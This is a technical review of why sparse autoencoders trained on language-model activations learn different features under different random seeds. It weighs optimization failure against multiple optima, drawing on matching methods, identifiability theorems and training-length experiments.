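# Testing whether better training makes sparse autoencoders agree across random seeds

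## Sparse autoencoders and their disagreement across random seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. A language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and revises the vector layer by layer. Individual entries are usually hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction stands for a single concept, or feature, such as a percent sign after a number or adverbs of frequency.

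Much of the interest in SAEs rests on the idea that these features belong to the model, so anyone who trained an SAE on it would find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same model and data and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In their main comparison, fewer than half of the features in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other. One possible reason is that training stops at poor solutions, in which case better training should make the runs agree more. Another is that the training objective has several equally good solutions, so runs could still differ however well they were trained. The main evidence on which reason matters more comes from later experiments that trained SAEs for longer, initialized them differently, changed their activation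 functions or pooled features from many runs.

### What an SAE computes

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias e, and passes the result through an activation function σ that sets most entries to zero. This leaves a vector z with one number for each latent, the name for a single unit of the SAE. The second half, the decoder, multiplies z by another matrix D, adds a bias d, and returns x̂, an approximation of the original vector:

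z = σ(Ex + e),  x̂ = Dz + d

Each latent therefore has an encoder vector, a row of E, which is the pattern it detects, and a decoder vector, a column of D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and it contains far more vectors than the activation space has dimensions. The main SAEs of Paulo and Belrose have 32,768 latents for activation vectors with 768 entries.

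Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write its usual form as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and λ sets the balance between them. The two goals conflict. With a given training method and a dictionary of fixed size, using fewer latents per input typically means a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually report the sparsity level (the number of latents active on one input, written k or L0) alongside the explained variance, which is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

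A small example has two-entry activation vectors and three latents. The decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder vectors equal them, and the biases are zero. The activation function keeps only the largest encoder value. The input (3, 4) gives the encoder values 3, 4 and 5, so z is (0, 0, 5) and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the input perfectly from one latent. The first two latents could have produced the same vector with the coefficients 3 and 4, but both would have had to be active. The input (3, 1) gives the encoder values 3, 1 and 2.6, so only the first latent is active and the output is (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

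The experiments on seeds mostly use one of three activation functions. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Its sparsity comes from an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and the loss is just the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models at OpenAI. JumpReLU, proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent and sets it to zero otherwise. Its penalty counts the active latents directly.

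Many latents in large SAEs often stop activating during training. A latent that never activates doesn't affect the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. At each step, they reconstruct the remaining error, x − x̂, using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest encoder values. They then add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. Together with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, this cut the share of dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. Dead latents also make dictionaries from different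 seeds disagree, because the direction of a latent that died early depends more on its random initialization than on the data.

### Matching latents before comparing runs

The loss does not depend on the order of the latents. Shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder, and the columns of its decoder to match, leaves its function and features unchanged, but comparing latents with the same index before and after the shuffle would show almost no resemblance. Two independently trained SAEs that had learned identical features would likewise list them in different orders. Measuring agreement across seeds therefore requires first matching the latents in one run to those in the other.

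The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose use it to match the latents of one SAE one-to-one with those of another, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s for assignment problems, finds that pairing without trying every permutation. Even so, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in an earlier blog post on the same experiments that matching SAEs with 131,000 latents requires eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

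A rule that takes less computation matches each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and lets several latents share one neighbour. The two rules can give different results for the toy dictionary. Suppose a second run learned (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The latent (0, 1) has an exact copy there. Both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have (0.8, 0.6) as their nearest neighbour, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.96, so under the nearest-neighbour rule all three latents have a close counterpart. One-to-one matching can use (0.8, 0.6) only once. It matches it with (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1, 0) matched with (0.6, −0.8), at a cosine of 0.6.

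The choice of matching rule hardly matters in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that switching rules left the share of matched features essentially unchanged. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) prefer nearest neighbours. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they compared their matched sets with Hungarian ones and measured an overlap of 0.978 (the size of the intersection divided by that of the union).

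Both groups count a match as real when the cosine reaches 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far above chance in 768 dimensions, where even the closest of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine below 0.2 with a given vector. EleutherAI says it chose 0.7 because that cut-off excludes more than 99% of the cases in which matching on encoder vectors and matching on decoder vectors give a latent different partners. Such a disagreement suggests that the latent has no true counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one lowers agreement for every type of SAE they tried but doesn't change their ranking. Comparisons between training methods are therefore more reliable than any single agreement percentage.

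Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 may not do the same job, because latents can write similar directions and still activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents do the same job in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed the contribution of its Hungarian match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's final output. The second change closely reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Those pairs include weak matches, so the low end doesn't measure how well the 0.7 rule works. Li also fitted a rule to predict from the vectors alone which matches would reproduce the change. It requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine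 of at least 0.71, so a decoder threshold of 0.7 is lenient by comparison.

Other papers skip the threshold and average the cosines of all matched pairs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) calls this average PW-MCC and reports 0.80 for TopK SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses nearly the same quantity but calls it decoder cosine similarity, and uses "MCC" for the correlation between matched latents' activations. An average of 0.80 could come from a dictionary in which every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or from one in which most pairs are identical and the rest unrelated, so it does not mean that 80% of features recur. These two dictionaries would get very different scores under a threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly reports the mean nearest-neighbour cosine along with the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine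 above 0.7 and the share that passes the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose.

How much two SAEs appear to agree can depend heavily on the measure. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, both on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Encoder matching and decoder matching gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7.

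All of these measures compare runs two at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a score for each individual feature, and for that they needed many runs. They train N + 1 SAEs that differ only in their seed, choose one as the anchor, and for each of its latents count how many of the other N dictionaries contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. If X is that count, the estimated reappearance probability is

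p̂ = X / N

They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with k = 64. A stable feature therefore reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and an unstable one in four or fewer. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and the mean reappearance probability was roughly 0.75.

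### The baseline result

Paulo and Belrose trained their main pair of SAEs on the output of the feedforward block in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs used TopK and trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They received the same data in the same order, so any difference between them came from their starting weights.

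They compute one Hungarian matching from the encoder vectors and another from the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents and both cosines are at least 0.7. By this strict test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The cosines formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of weak matches, so most latents either had a clear counterpart in the other SAE or had nothing close to one.

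The published figure of 42% is the one to use, but EleutherAI's earlier blog post gave 53% for a pair of SAEs described as having the same model, layer, width and amount of text. This eleven-point gap is a reason not to rely on small differences in later experiments. The 42% does not contradict the mean of 0.75 that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Their mean is also a share of matched features, averaged over pairs of runs, but they compare only decoder vectors, on a different model, with dictionaries half as wide.

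Agreement was lower still in Llama 3 8B, the largest model Paulo and Belrose tried, where SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward block shared only 30% of their features. That experiment differed from the Pythia one in several ways, including the model and the training text, so the drop from 42% to 30% does not show that greater width lowers agreement. Better evidence comes from Pythia, where Paulo and Belrose varied only the number of latents and the shared fraction fell as that number grew. EleutherAI also tried a looser test at 131,000 latents, which dropped the cosine threshold and required only that the two matchings pick the same partner. More than 30% of latents still failed it.

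To test whether a few more seeds would recover all the missing features, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and matched all 36 pairs. For every group of two to nine SAEs, they took each member in turn as the base and counted its latents that had no counterpart in any other member. With all nine, about 35% of latents were still found in only one SAE. This share fell slowly as seeds were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that declines to zero. The better-fitting curve implies that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds one trained, though nine runs are little evidence for that extrapolation.

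The result holds in several layers and models. In Pythia, agreement was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last layer. Paulo and Belrose also found seed dependence in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of latents recur between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. The activation function, the value of k and the length of training all affect the share of latents that recur.

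Many of the unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose (2025) called "orphans" in the preprint of their paper, have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and measured how well a model could use the explanation to tell activating text from other text. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Features that recurred in more seeds scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of the latents found in a single SAE also scored well. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs to show the contrast, so these examples are not typical.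 A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights can still get high scores. Even so, a researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss some interpretable features that another seed would have found.

### Two explanations

Ghosh and colleagues set out the conditions under which two SAEs should learn the same features. Their theorem concerns runs on different amounts of data, but its logic also applies to seeds, where it is simpler because two runs with the same architecture, loss and data minimize exactly the same function. The runs must agree if both reach the minimum and if every dictionary that achieves it contains the same features up to reordering, a condition called identifiability. If they disagree, either training did not reach the minimum (the optimization failure hypothesis) or different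 dictionaries achieve the same best loss (the multiple optima hypothesis). Both hypotheses can be true at once, for different features in the same SAE.

SAEs trained with different seeds could disagree because different sets of latents can reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose that some of a model's activations are spread evenly over all directions in a plane. Rotating a set of latents within the plane would not change how well it reconstructs them, so the seed alone would determine which set the SAE learns. Imperfect training seems equally plausible at first as an explanation, because training is a step-by-step search from a random start and latents can die along the way.

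Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the nonconvexity of the loss, whose surface has many separate valleys where training can settle. They suggest that the problem may be worse for TopK SAEs because TopK is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can swap one active latent for another. They would have expected the different valleys to have more features in common. Their explanation is hard to dispute mathematically, but it is consistent with both hypotheses, because the valleys may or may not be equally deep. Nonconvexity also does not imply disagreement. Every reordering of the best dictionary is another minimum of the same loss, so the loss would have a vast number of valleys even if there were only one correct set of features and any two fully trained SAEs matched perfectly.

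## What a rise or a plateau in agreement would show

Researchers can't map the whole loss surface of an SAE, so they can't directly check whether its minima are equally deep. They can instead change how they train SAEs and measure the effect on loss and cross-seed agreement. If seeds disagree because optimization fails, better training should improve both together. If they disagree because the loss has multiple optima, the runs should stay apart even at the lowest loss. But agreement can rise without the solutions getting better, and a loss that has stopped falling isn't necessarily the lowest possible.

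### Three causes of disagreement

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will end up with matching features under four assumptions:

1. Both runs have the same objective, which includes the architecture, the loss and the preparation of the data.
2. As the training sample grows, the loss on the sample approaches the loss over the whole distribution of activations, for every possible SAE.
3. Training approaches the lowest loss possible on its sample.
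4. All the best SAEs contain the same features up to reordering, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

The core of the proof is one inequality. Let R(θ) be the loss of an SAE with weights θ over the whole distribution, and R* the lowest value it can take. Let a be the largest gap, for any SAE, between the loss on the sample and the loss over the distribution. Let η be the amount by which a run misses the lowest loss on its sample. The trained SAE, θ̂, then satisfies

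R(θ̂) ≤ R* + 2a + η

The gap a counts twice because the argument goes from the distribution to the sample and back. Identifiability means that an SAE whose features are at least ε away from the best ones has a loss of at least R* + Δ(ε), where Δ(ε) is positive. A run can therefore end that far away only if 2a + η is at least Δ(ε). More data shrinks a, and better optimization shrinks η. Once 2a + η is below Δ(ε), both runs must be within ε of the same features.

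Each cause of disagreement corresponds to one quantity in this argument. If there is too little data, a is large. If optimization fails, η stays large. If there are multiple optima, a quite different dictionary has the same best loss, so Δ(ε) is zero for some sizeable ε. In that case, neither more data nor better training guarantees agreement.

When two runs differ only in their seed, they train on the same tokens and minimize the same sample loss, so a gap between the sample and the distribution cannot by itself make their dictionaries differ. The amount of data can still matter if several dictionaries fit a small sample equally well and a larger sample would favour one of them. SAE training also tends to use each token only once, so a longer run has both more data and more optimization steps, and either could explain a rise in agreement.

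The inequality also shows that the two main hypotheses can be hard to distinguish. Suppose two very different dictionaries have losses that differ by a hundredth of a percent. There is still one best solution, and a perfect optimizer would find it every time. An ordinary training run will probably stop with an η larger than that difference, and its seed will determine which dictionary it learns. This may well happen in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from a reconstruction barely lowers its explained variance, so exchanging one set of them for another may also change the loss very little.

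Agreement between two runs does not confirm the theorem's assumptions, since both runs could have ended at the same poor solution. The theorem also assumes identifiability and gives no estimate of Δ(ε) for a real SAE.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two SAEs have nearly the same features if three conditions hold. Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input with a small error, the decoder vectors active on any pair of inputs must be close to perpendicular, and the features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The match becomes exact as the error goes to zero, so the result gives less assurance about SAEs that leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained.

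### Reading the loss and the agreement together

An experiment that changes the training can have four main outcomes.

| Loss | Agreement | What the result supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Optimization failure: the earlier runs had stopped at worse solutions, and these differed | The change may also have altered the objective or given the runs a common start |
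| Unchanged | Rises | Multiple optima: the change leads runs to the same one of several equally good solutions | The old and new solutions may be equally poor |
| Falls | Does not rise | Multiple optima, weakly: training had been poor, but fixing that did not remove the disagreement | The runs may have moved to better solutions that are still not the best |
| Levels off | Levels off short of full agreement | Multiple optima, if the loss is at its lowest possible value | All the runs may be stuck at equally poor solutions |

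Nelson and colleagues obtained two of these outcomes with the same set of models. They started from an ordinary TopK SAE and first replaced its activation function with AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero, so latents can be negative. They then added a penalty that pushes the decoder vectors of latents active together toward being perpendicular, and finally an encoder that revises its choice of active latents over five rounds. For each version, they trained several seeds and averaged the absolute cosines of the matched decoder vectors.

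On synthetic activations built from 4,096 random directions, the error fell from 0.447 for TopK to 0.001 for the model with all three changes, and the mean matched cosine rose from 0.606 to 0.999. We would expect this pattern if optimization failure caused the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the original TopK runs had failed to find their best solutions, because each version has a different architecture with its own lowest possible loss. The five-round encoder can compute codes that a one-step encoder cannot, so at least part of the improvement came from a more capable model.

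The result on real activations was different. In Pythia 160M, the model with all three changes again had the lowest error, 0.148 against 0.166 for TopK, but its mean matched cosine was slightly lower, at 0.797 against 0.813. The pattern was the same in the vision model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is the main remaining barrier for the model with all three changes. That could be right, but the numbers don't establish it, because a more flexible encoder might also allow a wider range of dictionaries to reach the same loss, which would lower agreement even with perfect optimization. Training the same model for longer would be a better test, because its objective would not change.

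In their experiments on Pythia, AbsTopK alone raised the error to 0.177 and the mean cosine to 0.873, so the runs agreed more but reconstructed worse. The table doesn't include this combination, and better optimization of an unchanged objective cannot explain it.

### Why equal loss does not prove multiple optima

If several seeds finish with almost identical losses but different features, the solutions could be equally good, which would mean the objective has no single answer, but they could just as well be equally bad.

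Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how training can get stuck in this way. They assume that activations are sums of fixed feature directions and that features are so sparse that two rarely occur together. The loss is then approximately a weighted sum of the separate errors on each feature. As long as every latent keeps responding to the same features, this loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. Tang and colleagues look for partial minima, points where changing the encoder or decoder alone doesn't lower the loss, and call one spurious if its loss is above the lowest possible loss.

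Their worked example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The first latent has the encoder vector (1, 1), so it responds equally to both features, and its decoder vector is (½, ½). The second latent is dead. Either feature produces the output (½, ½), with a squared error of ½, so the total loss is 1. Giving each feature its own latent would bring the loss to 0, but no small change to the weights reduces the loss, because the live latent is already the best compromise between the two features and the dead one gets no gradient.

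In a slightly larger example, with six perpendicular features and six latents, two runs can get stuck at the same loss and have no matching latents. In run A, one latent covers features 1, 2 and 3, three latents cover features 4, 5 and 6 separately, and two are dead. In run B, one latent covers features 4, 5 and 6, three latents cover features 1, 2 and 3 separately, and two are dead. Both runs have a loss of 2, and the best possible loss is 0. The latent that covers three features has a cosine of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of them, so no live latent in either run matches one in the other at the 0.7 threshold. There is only one best set of features and both runs missed it, although their equal losses and complete disagreement could be mistaken for evidence of multiple optima.

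Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are widespread in their simplified setting. Whenever some encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent covers two or more, the approximate loss has a spurious partial minimum at that division. The number of possible divisions grows very quickly with the number of features, so different seeds could easily end up in different divisions.

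It is less clear how far this carries over to real SAEs. Training may not stop at a partial minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss. The assumption about rare features is also strong. The theorem behind the approximation requires that, on average, at most one feature is active at a time, and even at that limit the guaranteed accuracy is no better than the largest possible error on an input. Tang and colleagues' own synthetic benchmark has about ten features active at once, and the main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues use 64 latents on every input.

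There is some evidence that SAE training on a real model can stop at a poor solution. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. In one run, they resampled dead latents after 5,000 steps, reinitializing them toward directions the SAE was reconstructing badly. That run reached a lower final loss than ordinary training, so the ordinary run had not found the best solution available. The comparison was between training curves, though, so it doesn't show whether resampling would make different seeds agree.

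The same theory allows multiple optima. When an SAE has more latents than there are features, many settings of the weights can bring the approximate loss to zero, and some of them contain none of the true features. Training doesn't necessarily find such solutions, however. On the synthetic benchmark, a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 84.9% of the 1,000 true features at a cosine similarity above 0.95.

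### How agreement can rise without better optimization

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which shows how an objective can force runs to agree. They choose a few known directions, such as the average embedding of all the images in one class, and penalize the distance between these directions and the encoder and decoder vectors of certain latents. They aimed to recover more true features, and on the synthetic benchmark the share of unanchored features that a TopK SAE recovered rose modestly, from 84.9% to 87.6%. But with a strong enough penalty, two seeds would agree on the anchored latents however badly they reconstructed the activations.

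Any new penalty or constraint raises a milder form of the same problem. It can make runs agree more by ruling out most of the solutions that scored equally well under the old objective, but it may also rule out the best solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that several changes to the objective lowered both the share of unstable features and the explained variance. The values of two different losses are not comparable, because one may include a penalty that the other lacks, so a fair comparison uses reconstruction error or explained variance at the same sparsity level.

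Sharing a starting point can also raise agreement. Two SAEs with identical initial weights agree perfectly before any training, when their loss is still very high. If they then train on different data, some of their final agreement may be left over from the start. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this affected an earlier study, which matched features across layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had initialized from a single seed. To show that training makes runs that start apart move together (stabilization), an experiment needs independent starting points and measurements of agreement during training as well as at the end.

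### A plane in which every rotation is equally good

The earlier example of activations that cover all directions in a plane evenly is useful for checking the measures of agreement because the cause of any disagreement is known. Suppose every activation has length 1 and an SAE has three latents, one of which is active at a time. The best arrangement places the decoder vectors 120 degrees apart, so each latent handles the inputs within 60 degrees of its own direction. The average squared error is about 0.293. Rotating the whole dictionary, encoder and decoder together, does not change this error.

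A second run would have its own random angle. Each vector's nearest counterpart would then be between 0 and 60 degrees away, with every value equally likely. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so the match passes the threshold with probability 45.6/60, or about 76%. The three latents pass or fail together, so two runs with independent random angles would appear to share all their features about three times out of four.

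With more latents, the threshold doesn't detect the disagreement at all. Eight evenly spaced vectors are 45 degrees apart, so the nearest counterpart is at most 22.5 degrees away and the cosine is at least 0.92. Four vectors are enough to pass every time, though only just. By the definition of Gerasimov and colleagues, all eight latents would be stable, with a reappearance probability of 1, even though nothing in the data favours one set of eight directions over another.

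In the full 768-dimensional activation space of Pythia 160M or GPT-2, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The 0.7 threshold is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so it is very good at excluding chance matches between directions that could point anywhere in that space. It is much less effective when many latents lie in a few dimensions.

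A common baseline has the same limitation. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on neural networks that solve physics equations, compares the matched cosines of different seeds with those of random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size. This tests whether the match is better than chance in the full space. Testing whether latents in a small subspace agree on more than the subspace itself would require drawing the random directions from that subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues link unstable features to shared subspaces, although those subspaces have far more than two dimensions.

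Comparing activations can reveal disagreement that the cosines don't show. If eight vectors are rotated by nearly half a step, each latent still has a cosine of about 0.92 with its match, but the two are active together on only about half of their inputs. *PhysSAE* reports activation correlations as well as cosines because the two can behave differently. On Pythia, Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs had a mean matched cosine of 0.813, but the intersection over union of the sets of active latents in two runs was only 0.398. Some of this disagreement may come from unstable codes rather than rotated features, since they also prove that two encoders can use the same dictionary differently and reconstruct equally well.

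Language models contain shapes on which ties of this kind could arise. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found days of the week arranged in a cycle and colours on a curved surface in activations from Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can cover such a shape with latents that each respond to a small part of it, and the boundaries between the parts can fall in many places. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue that different starting points may therefore produce different but equally valid dictionaries.

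However, real data are unlikely to produce a perfect tie. Texts mention some colours and days more than others, so one placement of the latents probably has a slightly lower loss than the rest. Δ(ε) would then be small but not zero. Better optimization could in principle remove the disagreement, but the loss might improve too little to notice.

### Two sharper checks

Starting a run from another run's solution could help resolve the ambiguity of equal losses. If run A ends with a lower loss than run B, a researcher could start a new run from A's weights and train it with B's data order and settings. If the new run stayed at the lower loss, a better solution was available to B, but B's training did not reach it. If A and B had equal losses and neither moved when restarted, both would be stable stopping points, but possibly poor ones. It would then be more informative to combine features from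 both runs before restarting. If the combined run reached a lower loss than either A or B, then neither original run had reached the best available solution.

The closest published experiment is by Gerasimov and colleagues, who pooled features from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and used the most frequently recurring ones to initialize a new SAE of the original size. They then tuned it on about 2 million tokens, whereas each original SAE had been trained on 1 billion. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and reached nearly the same explained variance as the standard one. If the standard runs had missed a much better solution made of stable features, this starting point should have made it easier to find. Explained variance did not clearly improve, which favours multiple optima. This evidence is not decisive, because longer tuning might have improved the new SAE.

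Before the tuning, every selected feature had a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more, but afterwards some had fallen below that. The tuning had moved away from the most reproducible dictionary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable features are simply mistakes that better optimization would correct. At least some unstable features seem to help with reconstruction.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, initialized an SAE for a larger model from one trained on a smaller model, which reduced training computation by up to 50%. A similar experiment between seeds could mostly use existing methods, but it would have to track the features as well as the computation.

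Another check is to follow the loss along a path between two trained SAEs. After matching their latents, a researcher would average the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. The usual summary is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) gives, for two networks A and B with similar losses, as

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

Here L is the loss and λ is the share of B in the mixture. A barrier near zero means the loss hardly rises along the path between the two networks. The latents have to be matched before the networks are mixed, because averaging the weights of unrelated latents would ruin both.

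This method comes from research on ordinary neural networks. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) summarizes two of the main findings. Networks that share their initial weights but see the data in different orders can often be joined by a straight line of low loss. Networks with different initial weights can lie in the same low-loss valley once their neurons have been matched. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that the second finding holds only under certain conditions, so it does not settle what would happen with SAEs.

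Two SAEs can lie in the same valley even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. For example, in the plane with three latents, two dictionaries can differ by a rotation of 60 degrees. Rotating one into the other follows a curved path on which the loss stays at 0.293. On the straight line, averaging their weights shortens the vectors, and the loss rises to about 0.337 halfway. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) looks for more general low-loss paths between independently trained networks, without matching their neurons first.

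No published study appears to have traced such a path between SAEs from different seeds. The closest work is *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask et al., 2024), which moved from a small SAE to a larger one by inserting or swapping in latents from the larger SAE. The reconstruction error fell steadily along the way. Exchanging latents in groups might also suit the comparison between seeds, because it avoids averaging pairs that have nothing in common. If the loss stayed level throughout, the two dictionaries would belong to a connected family of equally good solutions. Showing that no better solution exists outside that family would still require a lower bound on the loss or a search from a different starting point.

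## Longer training, more data and learning-rate schedules

The simplest way to improve an SAE's training is to train it for longer. Paulo and Belrose varied the length of training for their SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that both the share of matched features and the average cosine of matched latents rose with longer training. They published these results as curves, without the corresponding losses, so we can't tell how much the solutions improved. The 42% agreement in their main comparison comes from training on the full 8 billion tokens, or about 122,000 steps.

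Paulo and Belrose use this result to argue that feature absorption is unlikely to be the main reason that seeds disagree. Absorption happens when a general latent, such as one for words starting with L, fails to activate on a word like "lion" because a more specific latent already covers it. Longer training makes absorption worse but improves agreement between seeds. Data from Ghosh and colleagues also support this argument. Their ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had clearly more absorption after 500 million tokens than after 5 million, although more data made their features more reproducible.

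### Agreement during training

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on Pythia 160M, with three seeds each, for 500 million tokens (244,140 steps), and measured agreement at many points during training. The mean matched cosine rose steadily and was highest at the last step for every type. TopK finished highest, at 0.82. BatchTopK, which sets the average number of active latents over a batch instead of fixing it for each input, finished at 0.77 and was still climbing. The runs had independent starting weights, so shared initialization can't explain the increase in agreement.

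Song and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic data, where they could compare each dictionary with the true features. When the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were true features, agreement between runs and recovery of the true features rose together and ended at similar values, as we would expect if optimization failure caused the disagreement. But when they gave the SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, the mean cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true features and only 0.77 between runs. Recovering the true features takes only 80 good latents, but the comparison between runs averages over all 160, and nothing forces the spare ones to agree. Agreement can therefore stay well below 1 even when the runs have found all the true features.

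Training longer also doesn't seem to make up for a less reproducible training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) plots agreement against training progress for ordinary TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and for SAEs that couple each encoder vector to its decoder vector. The coupled SAEs had higher agreement early in training, and the ordinary ones had not caught up by the end.

Very small dictionaries can agree across seeds even when their training lengths differ. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-latent SAE with five seeds on sentence-level activations from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training stopped automatically after 17 to 35 passes over the data, yet on average 93.3% of latents matched, or 14 out of 15. With so few latents, each one probably has to cover a broad and common pattern, so the seed has little effect on what the SAE learns.

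### From 10 million to 10 billion tokens

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the longest sweep. They kept the GPT-2 setup of their main experiment and varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, or about 1,200 to 1.2 million steps at 8,192 tokens per step. For each training length, they trained a fresh set of seeds and counted the stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and the unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%.

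The unstable fraction fell early in the sweep and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable fraction was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly.

These two curves can behave differently because many features are neither stable nor unstable. In the main experiment, which used 1 billion tokens, 38% of features fell in between. If a feature goes from reappearing in 85 of 95 other runs to reappearing in 92, it becomes stable, but the unstable fraction doesn't change.

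A simple calculation suggests why longer training would help some features and not others. Suppose two runs are learning the same direction, but each has an independent error at right angles to it, r times as long as the direction itself. In a space with many dimensions, the two errors are almost perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the learned vectors is about

1 / (1 + r²)

With r = 0.8, the cosine is 0.61 and the pair fails the 0.7 threshold. If more training reduces r to 0.6, the cosine rises to 0.74 and the pair passes. Features with a definite target should cross the threshold one after another as their errors shrink. But if many directions fit the data equally well, each run settles on its own direction, and reducing the error around that direction doesn't make the runs agree.

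On this reading, the middle group mostly needed more training and the last 8% has multiple optima. This is plausible, but the sweep alone doesn't establish it. Gerasimov and colleagues plot the two fractions without the explained variance, so we don't know whether the loss had also levelled off. Runs caught in the kind of trap that Tang and colleagues describe, where one latent covers several features and others are dead, would also produce a plateau, because more steps would not free them.

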